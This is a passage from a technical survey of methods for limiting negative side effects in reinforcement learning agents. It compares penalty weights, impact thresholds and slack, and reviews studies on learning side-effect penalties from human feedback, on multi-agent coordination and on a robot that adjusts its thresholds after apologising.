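A threshold is in units of impact, so a designer who wants no broken bottles can set it near zero without knowing how many points a delivery earns or how many steps a detour takes. The right penalty weight depends on both, so the minimum weight needed differs from one gridworld to the next. Lindner and colleagues note that the weight usually has to convert between the units of reward and impact as well as express how much the designer cares about impact.

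This advantage depends on the impact measure. A count of broken bottles has a clear meaning, but few designers could say whether an attainable-utility penalty of 0.3 is acceptable. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) makes the weight easier to interpret by normalising this penalty, dividing it by the agent's total ability to pursue other goals if it does nothing. In the paper's gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the run, after which the agent can't pursue any other goal. The normalised penalty for finishing is therefore exactly 1, and the agent never finishes if the weight is above 1. The designer knows the largest useful weight in advance, although it would be 50 if the goal earned 50.

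Thresholds are harder to set for objectives without a natural zero. Zero is the best possible impact in the gridworlds, but the best possible task return depends on the layout. Qiu and colleagues object that earlier methods for priority orders need thresholds matched to the reward scale, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. In their test with two goals, they attribute the failure of Tercan and Prabhu's method to this difficulty, and the failure of LPPO to its sensitivity to the multiplier settings. Their objection applies more strongly to thresholds on tasks such as reaching a goal than to a limit on broken objects.

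A threshold and a weight also behave differently when a designer starts with a cautious setting and gradually relaxes it. With a weight, the designer starts so high that the agent does nothing, then lowers the weight until the agent does the job. Turner and colleagues observed that small weights caused side effects in a gridworld where the agent could push a crate into a corner. They suggested lowering the weight until the agent becomes effective, which gradually allows it more impact.

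Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that the designer might lower the weight a million times while the agent does nothing, and that the next reduction might skip the safe range and lead to dangerous behaviour. Lindner and colleagues add that a fixed step size may always skip the safe range. In the three-policy example, even tiny steps don't help, because damage jumps from 0 to 4 as the weight passes 1.5.

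Loosening a threshold carries less of this risk. If the limit rises from 0 to 2, the agent's expected damage can rise to at most 2, provided the estimates are accurate and some policy meets the limit. The designer therefore decides in advance how much worse the next setting can be. This is the strongest argument for thresholds, although it fails if the agent overestimates its impact return.

Slack on the task, by contrast, does not limit damage. In the three-policy example, a slack of 4 lets the agent choose the moderate policy over the careless one. If the moderate policy earned 5 instead of 6, the same slack would exclude it, and the agent would do 4 units of damage to avoid losing one more point.

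| | Penalty weight | Impact threshold | Slack on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Task return per unit of impact | Impact | Task return |
| If the task reward is 10 times larger | Multiply by 10 | No change | Multiply by 10 |
| If the impact reward is 10 times larger | Divide by 10 | Multiply by 10 | No change |
| Values that select the moderate policy | None | A limit from 2 to just under 4 | From 4 to just under 6 |
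| Guarantee with accurate estimates | None on damage or on the task alone | Limit on average damage, if some policy can meet it | Limit on average loss of task return |

No choice of threshold or weight can correct a poor impact measure. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste, and another produces a larger amount of harmless waste. The agent leaves the plant idle if the weight is high, and may choose the toxic reaction if the weight is lower. A limit on the mass of waste has the same flaw, because the toxic reaction meets it more easily. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a more general case, in which anything useful the agent does has a large measured impact, so no safe range exists. *Low impact agency* concludes that turning even a correct impact penalty into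 a satisfactory constraint is still an open problem.

### A procedure for setting the number

Choosing any of the three numbers is safest in a simulator, where a bad setting does no real damage. The procedure below uses the same two reference agents for all three.

1. Describe in words a few final states that are acceptable and a few that are not, and calculate the impact of each. If an unacceptable state scores as well as an acceptable one, change the measure before choosing a number.
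2. Train one agent that ignores impact and one that puts impact strictly first. In BreakableBottles, they should end with (41.6, −0.27) and (36, 0). If the impact-first agent stands idle, the job may have no harmless solution, and someone has to decide how much damage it is worth.
3. Calculate starting values from the two results. A threshold belongs between the two impact returns, such as −0.13, which leaves room for errors on both sides. Slack has to cover the difference in task return, which is 5.6 here. The minimum weight is the difference in task return divided by the difference in impact, or about 21. Start the weight several times higher, since 10 was too low for the agent in Sokoban although the calculation gives 6.
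4. Retrain from the cautious side. Loosen a threshold from 0 in equal steps, reduce slack in equal steps, and divide a weight by 2 each time. Record which policy the agent learns at each setting, and stop at the first one that does the job well enough.
5. Retrain with half and double the chosen number, using several random seeds. If the agent's behaviour changes, the number is close to a switching point.
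6. Freeze the number and test the agent on layouts that played no part in the choice. Count the runs with damage as well as the average damage.

The threshold has a practical advantage in the fourth step because the designer adjusts it in units of damage. Slack is convenient if the designer knows how much delay users will accept. A weight is reasonable if the job has a harmless solution and the designer can test a wide range of values, as in the four gridworlds.

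Several signs suggest that the number is wrong:

- The agent behaves exactly like the one that ignores impact. The threshold is probably too loose, the slack too small or the weight too low. Smith and colleagues' agents did this in Sokoban when the impact reward was ten times smaller.
- The agent does no damage, but its runs are long and its task return is low. The threshold is probably too strict, the slack too large or the weight too high.
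- Runs with different random seeds end in different policies. The number may be close to a switching point, or the estimates may be too noisy for any setting to work reliably.
- The agent's average damage is within the threshold, but some runs do far more. The designer needs a limit on single runs, and a tighter average may not provide one.
- The agent's behaviour changes after someone changes the points for a delivery. A weight or a fixed slack has to change with the task reward, while a threshold on impact doesn't.
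- The agent goes from idle to harmful between two neighbouring weights, however close together they are. There may be a compromise that no weight can select, so it is worth trying a threshold or a penalty that grows faster than the damage.

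## Learning the impact objective from people and adjusting it to them

A threshold or penalty weight can only limit damage that the impact measure includes. If the designer of a box-moving robot never thinks about dirt on the customer's rug, the robot's model of the house contains walls, distances and the box, but nothing about dirt. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), the robot learns the missing penalty after it has started work.

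This approach deals with damage that people dislike but can live with. If going around a rug takes ten times as long as crossing it, the owner may prefer some dirt on the rug. The agent therefore puts the task first and the impact objective second, but can give up a little task performance to reduce its impact. Keeping the learned penalty separate from the task reward also keeps earlier testing useful. If engineers rewrote the reward of a tested driving system each time they found a new side effect, they might have to take the system off the road and test it again.

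### Solve the task, learn the penalty, plan again

The agent first solves its task with its existing model, ignoring side effects. It then collects examples of harmful and harmless actions and trains a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, to estimate a penalty for every action in every state. Finally, it plans again with the task reward and the learned penalty as separate objectives, using the slack rule of Wray and colleagues.

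The method assumes that the original model is good enough for the task and that damage appears immediately after the action that causes it. The agent's state must also contain a feature that correlates with the damage. A robot that knows only its location can learn to avoid one rug, but to recognise a rug in another room, it must also record the type of floor.

Once the agent knows which actions do damage, it can calculate the slack it needs:

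δ = | V*(s₀) − V̂(s₀) |

V*(s₀) is the best task return from the start state, and V̂(s₀) is the best return after the planner removes every action that has a side effect. If the shortest route across the rug takes 20 steps and the shortest route around it takes 23, the slack is 3 (without discounting). Saisubramanian and her co-authors prove that this is the smallest slack that avoids all damage. The user has to choose the slack if no route is left, in which case the calculation returns infinity, or if the calculated delay is unacceptable.

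The calculation leaves out repair because the study covers only damage that the agent can't undo. If opening a door counted as harmful in the Doors gridworld, the planner would rule out that action and send the agent through the corridor, giving a slack of 4. The agent could instead go through the doors and close them behind it with a slack of only 2.

The agent also uses all the slack it is given, even when doing so reduces the penalty only slightly. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), by the same three researchers, gives an example in which a slack of 25% leaves a penalty of 3 and a slack of 50% leaves none. On a 40-step job, an agent with the larger slack may take ten more steps to remove those 3 points. In their test worlds, one mild splash of water carries a penalty of 5.

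### Forms of feedback and their biases

The 2020 study compared several ways of collecting the examples. With most of them, the agent learns only whether an action is acceptable, so it records a penalty of 0 for acceptable actions and 10, the largest penalty in the problem, for the rest.

| Feedback | What the person does | How it can mislead the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | Gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | No sampling bias, but people can rarely name exact penalties |
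| Strict approval | Rejects every randomly chosen action that does damage | Mild and severe damage look the same |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only severely damaging actions | Mild damage looks harmless |
| Corrections | Watches the agent work, stops it and names a better action | Every other action in that state looks harmful, and the agent learns only about states on its own route |
| Demonstrations | Does the whole job a few times | Any difference from the agent's plan looks harmful, and other states stay unknown |
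| Exploration | Nothing during learning, if a simulator supplies the penalties | The agent learns mostly about states near its usual route |

When some damage is unavoidable, strict approval can lead the agent to choose the more damaging option. For example, if one route involves three mildly damaging pushes, with a true penalty of 15, and another involves two severe ones, with a true penalty of 20, the agent records penalties of 30 and 20 and takes the second route.

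Saisubramanian and her co-authors tested the feedback in two simulated worlds, each with five layouts on a 15 × 15 grid. In the first, a robot pushes a box to a goal, and each action has a cost of 1. Each push over one type of floor adds a penalty of 10, and each push over another adds 5. In the second, a car's fast moves have a cost of 1 and its slow moves a cost of 2. Driving fast through a puddle adds a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. The simulated people gave feedback by fixed rules, so they never hesitated or made mistakes.

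Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the damage after 500 answers. Corrections needed the fewest examples, but someone has to watch the robot constantly. Lenient approval did worse because the agent never learned about mild damage. Demonstrations did better than no feedback, but adding more didn't always help. A demonstrated detour may also exceed the agent's slack, in which case the agent can't follow it.

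The agent explored by taking a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the results were similar at all three rates. It saw only a small part of the map, but that part contained the states that mattered for its task. Exploring a real house would cause the damage that the agent is supposed to learn about, so the experiments used a simulator, where a designer has to specify the penalties.

The learning problem was small. The predictor saw two features in the box world (whether the robot was pushing, and the type of floor), with six combinations, and three in the driving world (speed, puddle and pedestrian), with eight. When the 2022 study removed the floor type, the puddles and the pedestrians from the agent's state, learning suffered under every form of feedback. An agent that sees only whether it is pushing predicts the same penalty for every push, so it has no reason to prefer one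 floor to another. With these methods, the designer doesn't have to list the side effects but still has to list the features that might matter.

The study also included a single-penalty agent, which subtracted 0.8 times a penalty learned from random queries. It did poorly no matter how many answers it received. With a perfect model of the damage, it did much better, sometimes about as well as an agent that knew every side effect in advance. The researchers tried only weights from 0.1 to 0.9, so a larger weight might have narrowed the gap.

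A robot could also mix forms of feedback. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a robot that must avoid breaking vases asks for detailed feedback in a few states and easier feedback elsewhere. It chooses the form that should teach it the most about side effects, measured by how far its current beliefs differ from what people have told it.

### When the slack is too small

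With less slack than the calculated amount, the agent avoids only some of the damage or none of it. The 2020 study tried 40% to 100% of the calculated slack in the box world. As the slack grew, average damage tended to fall and the cost of the task rose only slightly. Some feedback methods did not benefit from more slack because the agent hadn't learned which actions to avoid. In layouts where every route did some damage, the researchers set the slack to 15% of the task's expected cost, since the calculated slack had usually been below that in the other layouts.

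A slack that is large enough in total can still fail, because the planner allows only a fraction of it at each choice. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2023) show this with a small box world in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*. The robot has to cross a rug, and it can protect the rug by wrapping the box at a cost of 5, which is exactly the slack. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rule allows a loss of only 0.05 in any one choice, so the robot never wraps the box, even when it knows every penalty in advance.

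The same failure appeared on 15 × 15 grids. With slacks of 15%, 20% and 25%, the 2020 method did damage in about 97% of box-pushing runs and in every driving run, as often as an agent that ignored side effects. This is hard to reconcile with the success reported in 2020 in similar worlds. Part of the difference may come from the earlier experiments' discount factor of 0.95, which makes the allowance per choice five times larger for the same total.

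If the whole floor is rug, no slack will save it, but somebody could roll the rug up. The 2022 study calls this environment shaping. A person looks at sample runs of the agent's plan and picks the change with the highest value of

reduction in damage − cost of the change

The agent then plans again in the altered room. If it can no longer do its job within its slack, or if the damage hasn't fallen, the person returns the room to how it was. Removing a rug at a cost of 4 to avoid a penalty of 30 gives a net benefit of 26. The agent needs no knowledge of side effects, so the method also works when the agent's state leaves out the features relevant to them.

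### Damage that builds up over a run

The severity of a side effect can depend on the agent's whole run. One splash from a puddle may be tolerable, but a car that splashes people all the way to its destination is not. Such side effects are non-Markovian if the agent's state doesn't record how often it has splashed people. In Srivastava et al.'s environments, dirtying up to 25% of a rug is mild damage and dirtying more is severe. Driving fast through puddles for more than 25% of a route is mild damage if nobody is nearby and severe if pedestrians are.

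Their agent learns a finite state controller, a small machine with a handful of memory nodes, from labelled example runs. A function written by the designer turns each step into true-or-false facts, such as "there was a puddle" and "the speed was high". The controller moves between nodes as it reads these facts, and at the end of the run it outputs "none", "mild" or "severe".

With 75 labelled runs and eight nodes, the controller classified 91% of new box-pushing runs correctly, compared with 67% with four nodes. In the driving world, it classified 89% correctly with 300 runs and seven nodes. Adding the controller's node to the agent's state multiplies the number of states by at most eight.

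The planner then maximises the task return under two kinds of limit:

Σₛ b₀(s) [V*(s) − V_π(s)] ≤ ζ
Σₜ γᵗ Pr(Eₜ = c) ≤ α_c, for each category of damage c

Here b₀(s) is the probability of starting in state s, ζ is the slack, Eₜ is the category of damage reported at step t, and α_c is the highest acceptable frequency of category c. The slack applies to the whole run, so the agent may use all of it at once, for example to wrap a box.

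The table gives the share of runs with severe damage when the user tolerates none.

| World and slack | Agent that ignores side effects | 2020 method, learned penalties | Planner with controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, 15% | 95% | 95% | No plan found |
| Box, 20% | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Box, 25% | 95% | 94% | 0% |
| Driving, 15% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Driving, 20% | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Driving, 25% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

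The 2020 method was never presented as handling damage that depends on history, so the test with immediate damage is fairer. In that test, too, the new planner avoided all damage in the box world at slacks of 20% and 25%, and caused damage in 0.05% of driving runs.

The two methods also fail differently when the slack is too small. In the box world, the new planner found no plan with a slack of 15%, so the user would know that a limit had to change. The 2020 method always produces a plan, and with too little slack that plan does the damage without warning. A user who wants the job done anyway may prefer the 2020 method, but has to measure the damage to learn that it happened.

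### Harm that only a team can cause

A robot that is harmless alone can cause harm when it acts alongside others. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, simulate robots that push boxes in neighbouring rooms. Pushing one box across a noisy floor disturbs nobody, but pushing several at once incurs a penalty of 10. In a second environment, painting robots block a corridor when more than one enters it, which incurs a penalty of 5, or 10 if a person is nearby.

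Each robot learns Q-values for its own task and discards actions that would lose more task value than its slack allows. Neighbouring robots share a second set of Q-values for their joint penalty. They exchange messages to find the combination of remaining actions that does the least harm, so no robot has to reveal its own task model.

With six box-pushing robots, this removed about 60% of the side effects, and task returns stayed within 90% of their original value. With seven robots in larger rooms, it removed 90% of the side effects. Both teams were allowed a slack of 100% in this comparison, but the six robots used 2.6% of it on average and the seven used 36%, so the slack a user sets is a poor guide to the delay they will see. Robots that split the joint penalty equally and didn't coordinate used more slack and avoided less harm.

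The method is meant to learn the penalty from people who approve or reject joint actions, but the experiments used simulated answers with no errors. In the box world, asking about randomly chosen situations worked nearly as well as knowing the penalty perfectly, but asking about situations from the robots' own runs gave less steady results, because the robots learned little about combinations they hadn't tried. Random questioning takes many more questions as teams grow. If each robot can be in 100 situations, two robots have 10,000 joint situations and three have a million.

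A central monitor can instead turn the joint penalty into a separate penalty for each robot. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, ask how far each robot could have reduced the harm by changing something under its control, such as the size of the shelf it carries. With R for the current joint penalty, R* for the largest possible one and Rᵢ for the lowest that robot i could have achieved, the blame is

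bᵢ = ½ (R* + R − Rᵢ), and robot i receives the share bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ of R

The published formula also adds a tiny constant. Suppose R* is 10 and two robots block a corridor, with a joint penalty of 8. The first robot could have reduced the penalty to 2, but the second could not have reduced it at all. Their blame is 8 and 5, so they receive penalties of 4.9 and 3.1. The second robot is penalized for harm it couldn't reduce because the formula adds R* to keep blame from becoming negative.

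The robots then plan again separately, each putting its task first. In a test with two real wheeled robots, the share of harmful states they encountered fell from 40% to 10%. The share rose to 47% under a variant of the single-penalty approach, in which each robot added consideration for others to its task reward. In simulations with 25 robots, having only the most blamed robots change their plans was enough. Some harm remained in certain layouts even when all the robots changed their plans, because the task came first.

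### Priorities that depend on where the robot is

A warehouse robot may need to prioritize speed on an open floor, avoiding slips on wet tiles, and staying out of people's way in narrow corridors. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, call each of these situations a context, with its own order of objectives. They plan for each context as if it covered the whole map, then combine the plans into one policy that follows each plan where its context applies.

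The assembled policy can trap the robot. If the corridor plan sends it to the open floor and the open-floor plan sends it back, it goes back and forth forever. The planner therefore checks whether the robot can reach the goal from every state. If it can't, the planner revises the plans for the least important contexts first and keeps the others fixed.

In the simulated warehouse, the robot reached its goal in all trials with this repair and in 83% without it. A version that learned which context applied where was trained on ten simulated expert runs per layout. It reached the goal in 96% of warehouse trials but only 63% of trials in a taxi world. An expert's action often fits several contexts, so it may not reveal which one the expert had in mind.

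These tests involved one robot at a time. *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) describes harm from joint actions as another context for a team, but leaves conflicts between robots in different contexts to future work.

### Raising a threshold after a complaint

People may agree that a crooked table and a frightened cat are both bad but disagree about which matters more. In *AI apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2023), an agent uses the user's reactions to find out which matters more to them. It learns policies for different priorities in advance, then switches between them by changing thresholds, with no further learning.

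The agent in their gridworld is a robot that collects rubbish in a living room and returns home. Its task objective is −1 per step and +50 for finishing. The first impact objective is −50 if the table ends up out of place, and the second is −50 if the robot runs over the cat's tail. The robot can put the table back and recover that penalty. With returns U₀ for the task, U₁ for the table and U₂ for the cat, and thresholds T₀, T₁ and T₂, it compares actions on these values in turn, and the first difference decides:

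min(U₀, T₀), min(U₁, T₁), min(U₂, T₂), then U₀, U₁, U₂

The first three comparisons bring every objective up to its threshold, and the last three improve whatever is left. If a threshold is set at the worst possible value, that objective has no effect on the first three comparisons, since every action meets it. The task threshold was 35 or −1,000 and each of the two impact thresholds was 0 or −50, which gives eight settings. A task threshold of 35 leaves enough time for the careful 15-step route.

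The robot trained for 4,000 episodes while cycling through the eight settings. Then the experimenters switched off learning and exploration and introduced a simulated user who cared about the table, the cat, both or neither. When the user became upset, the robot looked for an impact that had just occurred. It attributed that impact to its own actions, apologised with a prepared sentence and changed its thresholds to prioritise avoiding such impacts. It apologised at most once per episode.

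In both living rooms, the robot could not finish the job without disturbing the table or the cat. In room A the easy route disturbs the table, and in room B it disturbs the cat. The results table gives the accuracy of the apologies. It also gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the robot achieved each objective after the apology stage, averaged over the eight starting settings.

| Room and what the user minds | Accuracy | Apologies | Table spared | Cat spared | Job finished |
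|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, table | 94% | 345 | +51 | −14 | −44 |
| A, cat | 9% | 86 | 0 | +8 | −3 |
| A, both | 40% | 345 | +60 | −14 | −46 |
| B, table | 24% | 12 | +15 | −14 | +1 |
| B, cat | 99% | 78 | −84 | +85 | −9 |
| B, both | 99% | 800 | +15 | −14 | +1 |

The 24% average is misleading because it counts as 0% the six settings in which the robot never had to apologise. In the other two, the accuracy was 100% and 90%. Leaving out such settings raises the 9% only to about 19%. The two hazards in that room are close together, which may explain why the robot had trouble telling what had upset the user.

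High accuracy doesn't mean behaviour improved. In room B, the robot facing a user who minded both impacts kept running over the cat's tail and apologised in all 800 episodes, nearly always for the right reason. It had given priority to both the cat and the table, but ranked the table first.

In room A, the robot avoided moving the table mostly by leaving the rubbish where it was. It had never learned to finish the task promptly without moving the table, so raising the threshold could only select a policy of wandering or repeating a useless action until time ran out. Harland and colleagues regard giving up the task as desirable when the harm would be serious. Giving up seems excessive when the only harm is a table out of place, but the experiment had no way to correct this because none of the four simulated users objected to an unfinished task.

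### What the user has to supply

A fixed weight requires one number before the agent starts work and nothing from the user afterwards, whereas learned penalties require people to answer queries. The 2020 study used up to 7,000 queries, which would take almost ten hours at five seconds each. Using 500 queries already reduced damage greatly and would take about 40 minutes. The controller for the rug needed only 75 labels, but each one required judging a complete run.

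Most of this work comes from learning the impact measure, and a single-penalty agent that learned its measure in the same way would need it too. The priority order changes the other number the user supplies, from a penalty weight to a slack. To set a slack, the user decides how much longer a delivery may take, which is easier than deciding how many seconds saved would justify dirtying a rug. But the user gets the delay they asked for only if the planner applies the slack to the whole run.

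The apologising robot requires the least from its user, who only has to react. The robot must detect the reaction and work out its cause. This was easy in the simulation, because the robot could read the user's mood perfectly and only the robot's actions ever upset the user. A real person may frown because of a phone call, and a robot that attributes the frown to the table will raise the wrong threshold.

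In *Adaptive Alignment*, a follow-up without experiments, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose interpreting a user's reactions in light of that user's history and storing a preferred policy for each member of a household. They acknowledge that the agent can learn from a reaction only after it has misbehaved, and that changing its behaviour may not make up for the harm. The method is therefore better suited to minor mistakes, such as leaving a table crooked, than to losses that can't be undone.
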